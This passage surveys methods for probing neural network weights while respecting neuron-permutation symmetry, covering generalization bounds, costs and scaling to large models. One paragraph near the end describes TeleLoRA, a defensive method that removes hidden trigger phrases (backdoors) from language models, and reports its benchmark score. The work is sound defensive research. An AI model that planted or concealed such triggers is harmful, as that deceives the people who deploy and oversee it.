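Timings reported by Sarangi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many neuron orderings a plain perceptron could average over with the same compute as a Deep Weight Space network. The perceptron took 103 seconds to process 55,000 networks, and the Deep Weight Space network took 175 seconds. If time grows in proportion to the number of orderings, averaging over just two would make the perceptron slower than the Deep Weight Space network.

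Another way to use permutations in training is to add an explicit penalty. In *Text2Weight*, Tian, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates classifier weights from a text description. For a randomly chosen permutation, they penalized the squared difference between the model's output on permuted weights and its permuted output on the original weights. This difference is zero for an equivariant model. They report that the penalty worked better for their generator than training on permuted copies alone. Because they tested a generator, the result is at most weak evidence about probes.

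### What invariance saves in training data

A probe that isn't invariant has to learn from examples that reordered networks have the same answer, which takes data. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, put a number on the saving. For a model that is exactly invariant to a finite group G of transformations, and with enough training examples n, they bound the gap between training error and true error by an expression of the form

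A/√n + B/√(|G|n).

A depends on the range of the loss and on how certain we want to be. B depends on the size and dimension of the input space and on how much the transformations distort distances. The symmetry helps only in the second term, where each example counts as |G| examples, one for each transformed copy.

Suppose A = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000. With no symmetry, the bound is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. With a group of 100 transformations, it falls to 0.02, and a model without the symmetry would need about 300,000 examples to match that. Increasing the group to 10⁷⁰ transformations only lowers the bound to 0.01, because the A/√n term does not shrink as the group grows.

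These figures can't be applied directly to neuron order. The theorem requires a limit on the group's doubling dimension, which measures how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. Petrache and Trivedi point out that they lack such a limit for the group of all permutations of n items, so their main result doesn't cover that group.

The experiments are consistent with the general idea. When Navon and colleagues varied the number of training networks in a sine wave frequency prediction task, their equivariant probe did better than the baselines even with few examples. But it still benefited from training on several networks for each picture, as the rise from 67.1% to 75.1% shows. Permuted copies can't have caused that improvement, because the probe gives the same output for all of them. It must have come from other differences between networks that store the same picture.

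### When an imposed symmetry hurts

Invariance is harmful when the quantity a probe predicts changes under the transformations the probe ignores. For example, a probe that is invariant to rescaling must give the same reading for the units (1, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 0.5). In the earlier training example, the curvature of the loss was 5 at the first and 16.25 at the second. The best single answer for both is 10.6, which is off by about 5.6 each time, and more training data cannot reduce this error.

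Petrache and Trivedi describe the trade-off for a model that respects only a share λ of the transformations in a group. As λ grows, the error term for limited data shrinks like 1/√(nλ), where n is the number of training examples. If the data lack the symmetry, another error term grows with λ because the model is less able to fit them. The best λ minimizes the sum of the two terms. With more data, the first term matters less, so the best λ falls.

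When a probe predicts behaviour and the symmetries are exact neuron permutations, the second term is zero, because every behavioural property is invariant under those permutations. Enforcing invariance therefore does no harm in principle, but in practice it can discard helpful information when the target networks share a neuron order. Fine-tuned copies of one model usually do, so the tenth neuron plays much the same role in all of them. A probe that reads weights by position can use this directly, while an invariant probe has to infer each neuron's role from its weights.

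A designer can also impose too much symmetry by accident. The full version of NFN, which keeps the order of inputs and outputs fixed, scored 0.931 on SVHN. The smaller version, which relies on position codes instead, scored 0.856, although it did slightly better than the full version on stored pictures.

Training on transformed copies has its own trade-off. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) bound the gap between training error and true error by three terms: how far the transformed data differ from the original data, how much the trained model depends on its particular examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of transformations. They relate all three to the largest distance a transformation can move an input. Large movements make the model depend less on individual examples but can increase the other two terms.

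Permuting neurons moves a network's parameters a long way. Swapping the units (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, −1) moves the parameter list by a distance of 5.3, although the list's norm is only 4. For networks trained from independent random starts, the permuted copies should still be representative of the original data, because initialization and training normally treat all neurons in a layer alike, which makes every ordering of a trained network equally likely. Fine-tuned models, however, all share one ordering, so most of their permuted copies look unlike any model in the real collection.

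### Cost and access

The routes differ more in the access they require than in speed. The table describes using a trained probe to read one new target network.

| Route | What the user needs | Work per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit averaging | All the weights | One evaluation of the probe per ordering |
| Equivariant architecture | All the weights | One evaluation, with memory that grows with the number of weights |
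| ProbeGen | Permission to query the network | One run of the target per test input |
| HiddenProbe | Access to the hidden activations | The same runs, plus processing of every hidden layer |
| MVProbe | One weight matrix | A few matrix products |

In the timing table, NFN took 91 seconds for the 55,000 networks, ProbeGen 109, HiddenProbe 156 and Neural Functional Transformers 165. Sarangi and colleagues do not say whether these times include training updates. Either way, every probe in the table took between 1.7 and 3.2 milliseconds per network, so speed is not a reason to prefer any of them at this size.

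The probes that use test inputs are also small. For stored digits, ProbeGen and HiddenProbe have 0.4 million parameters each, compared with 15 to 22 million for the two versions of NFN, so the smaller probes' higher accuracy does not come from size. HiddenProbe can also use fewer test inputs. It roughly matched ProbeGen with half as many or fewer, though this result comes from a single training run.

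### Larger target networks

Almost all of these scores come from tiny networks. The greyscale classifiers have three convolutional layers of 16 channels and a final layer, for a total of 4,970 parameters. The transformers have two blocks and work with vectors of 32 numbers. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than one of those classifiers.

A weight-space network usually keeps several numbers for every weight of the target model. With 16 numbers per weight, at two bytes each, a single layer of the probe would produce 256 gigabytes of data for an 8-billion-parameter model. By contrast, running the same model on 128 sequences of 17 tokens takes about 35 trillion operations, which a modern AI chip can do in less than a second. Training ProbeGen would take far more computation, because it passes gradients through every example model.

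One way to reduce computation is to probe only a single layer. Heo and colleagues applied MVProbe to fine-tuned versions of ResNet-101 and ViT-Base, two image models with tens of millions of parameters, and to LoRA adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. LoRA adapters are well suited to probing because they are much smaller than the models they modify. The researchers wanted to find out what a model had learned when its documentation is missing or incomplete, as it is for about 23% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face. MVProbe also worked on layers where ProbeX, the earlier single-layer method, did little better than chance. But both methods depend on neuron order, so these results may not carry over to independently trained models.

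Methods that respect permutation symmetry can scale to language models if they don't process all the weights at once. In *TeleLoRA*, Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) trained one permutation-equivariant network across eight language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The network is meant to repair models that contain a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. For each weight matrix, it takes the matrix's input activations on about 50 reference texts and produces a LoRA adapter. Reordering the neurons reorders the adapter to match, and the order of the texts doesn't matter. The same small network handles every layer of a given type, which cuts memory use by a factor of 25 to 100.

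Lin and colleagues tested TeleLoRA on 21 language models whose triggers they did not know. The benchmark's main score is the proportional reduction in attack success multiplied by the proportion of general-knowledge performance the model kept. TeleLoRA scored 0.51, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary adapter trained on the target model with all the available examples and 0.52 for another entrant in the competition. This is evidence that an equivariant network can work across language models of different sizes, although TeleLoRA outputs a change to the model rather than a measurement of it.

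The number of examples may limit probes more than memory does. The stored-digit benchmark supplies 55,000 labeled training networks, whereas TeleLoRA had eight language models. With so few models, a probe needs whatever reduction in training examples a correct symmetry can provide, but the comparisons above tested the routes where examples were plentiful.
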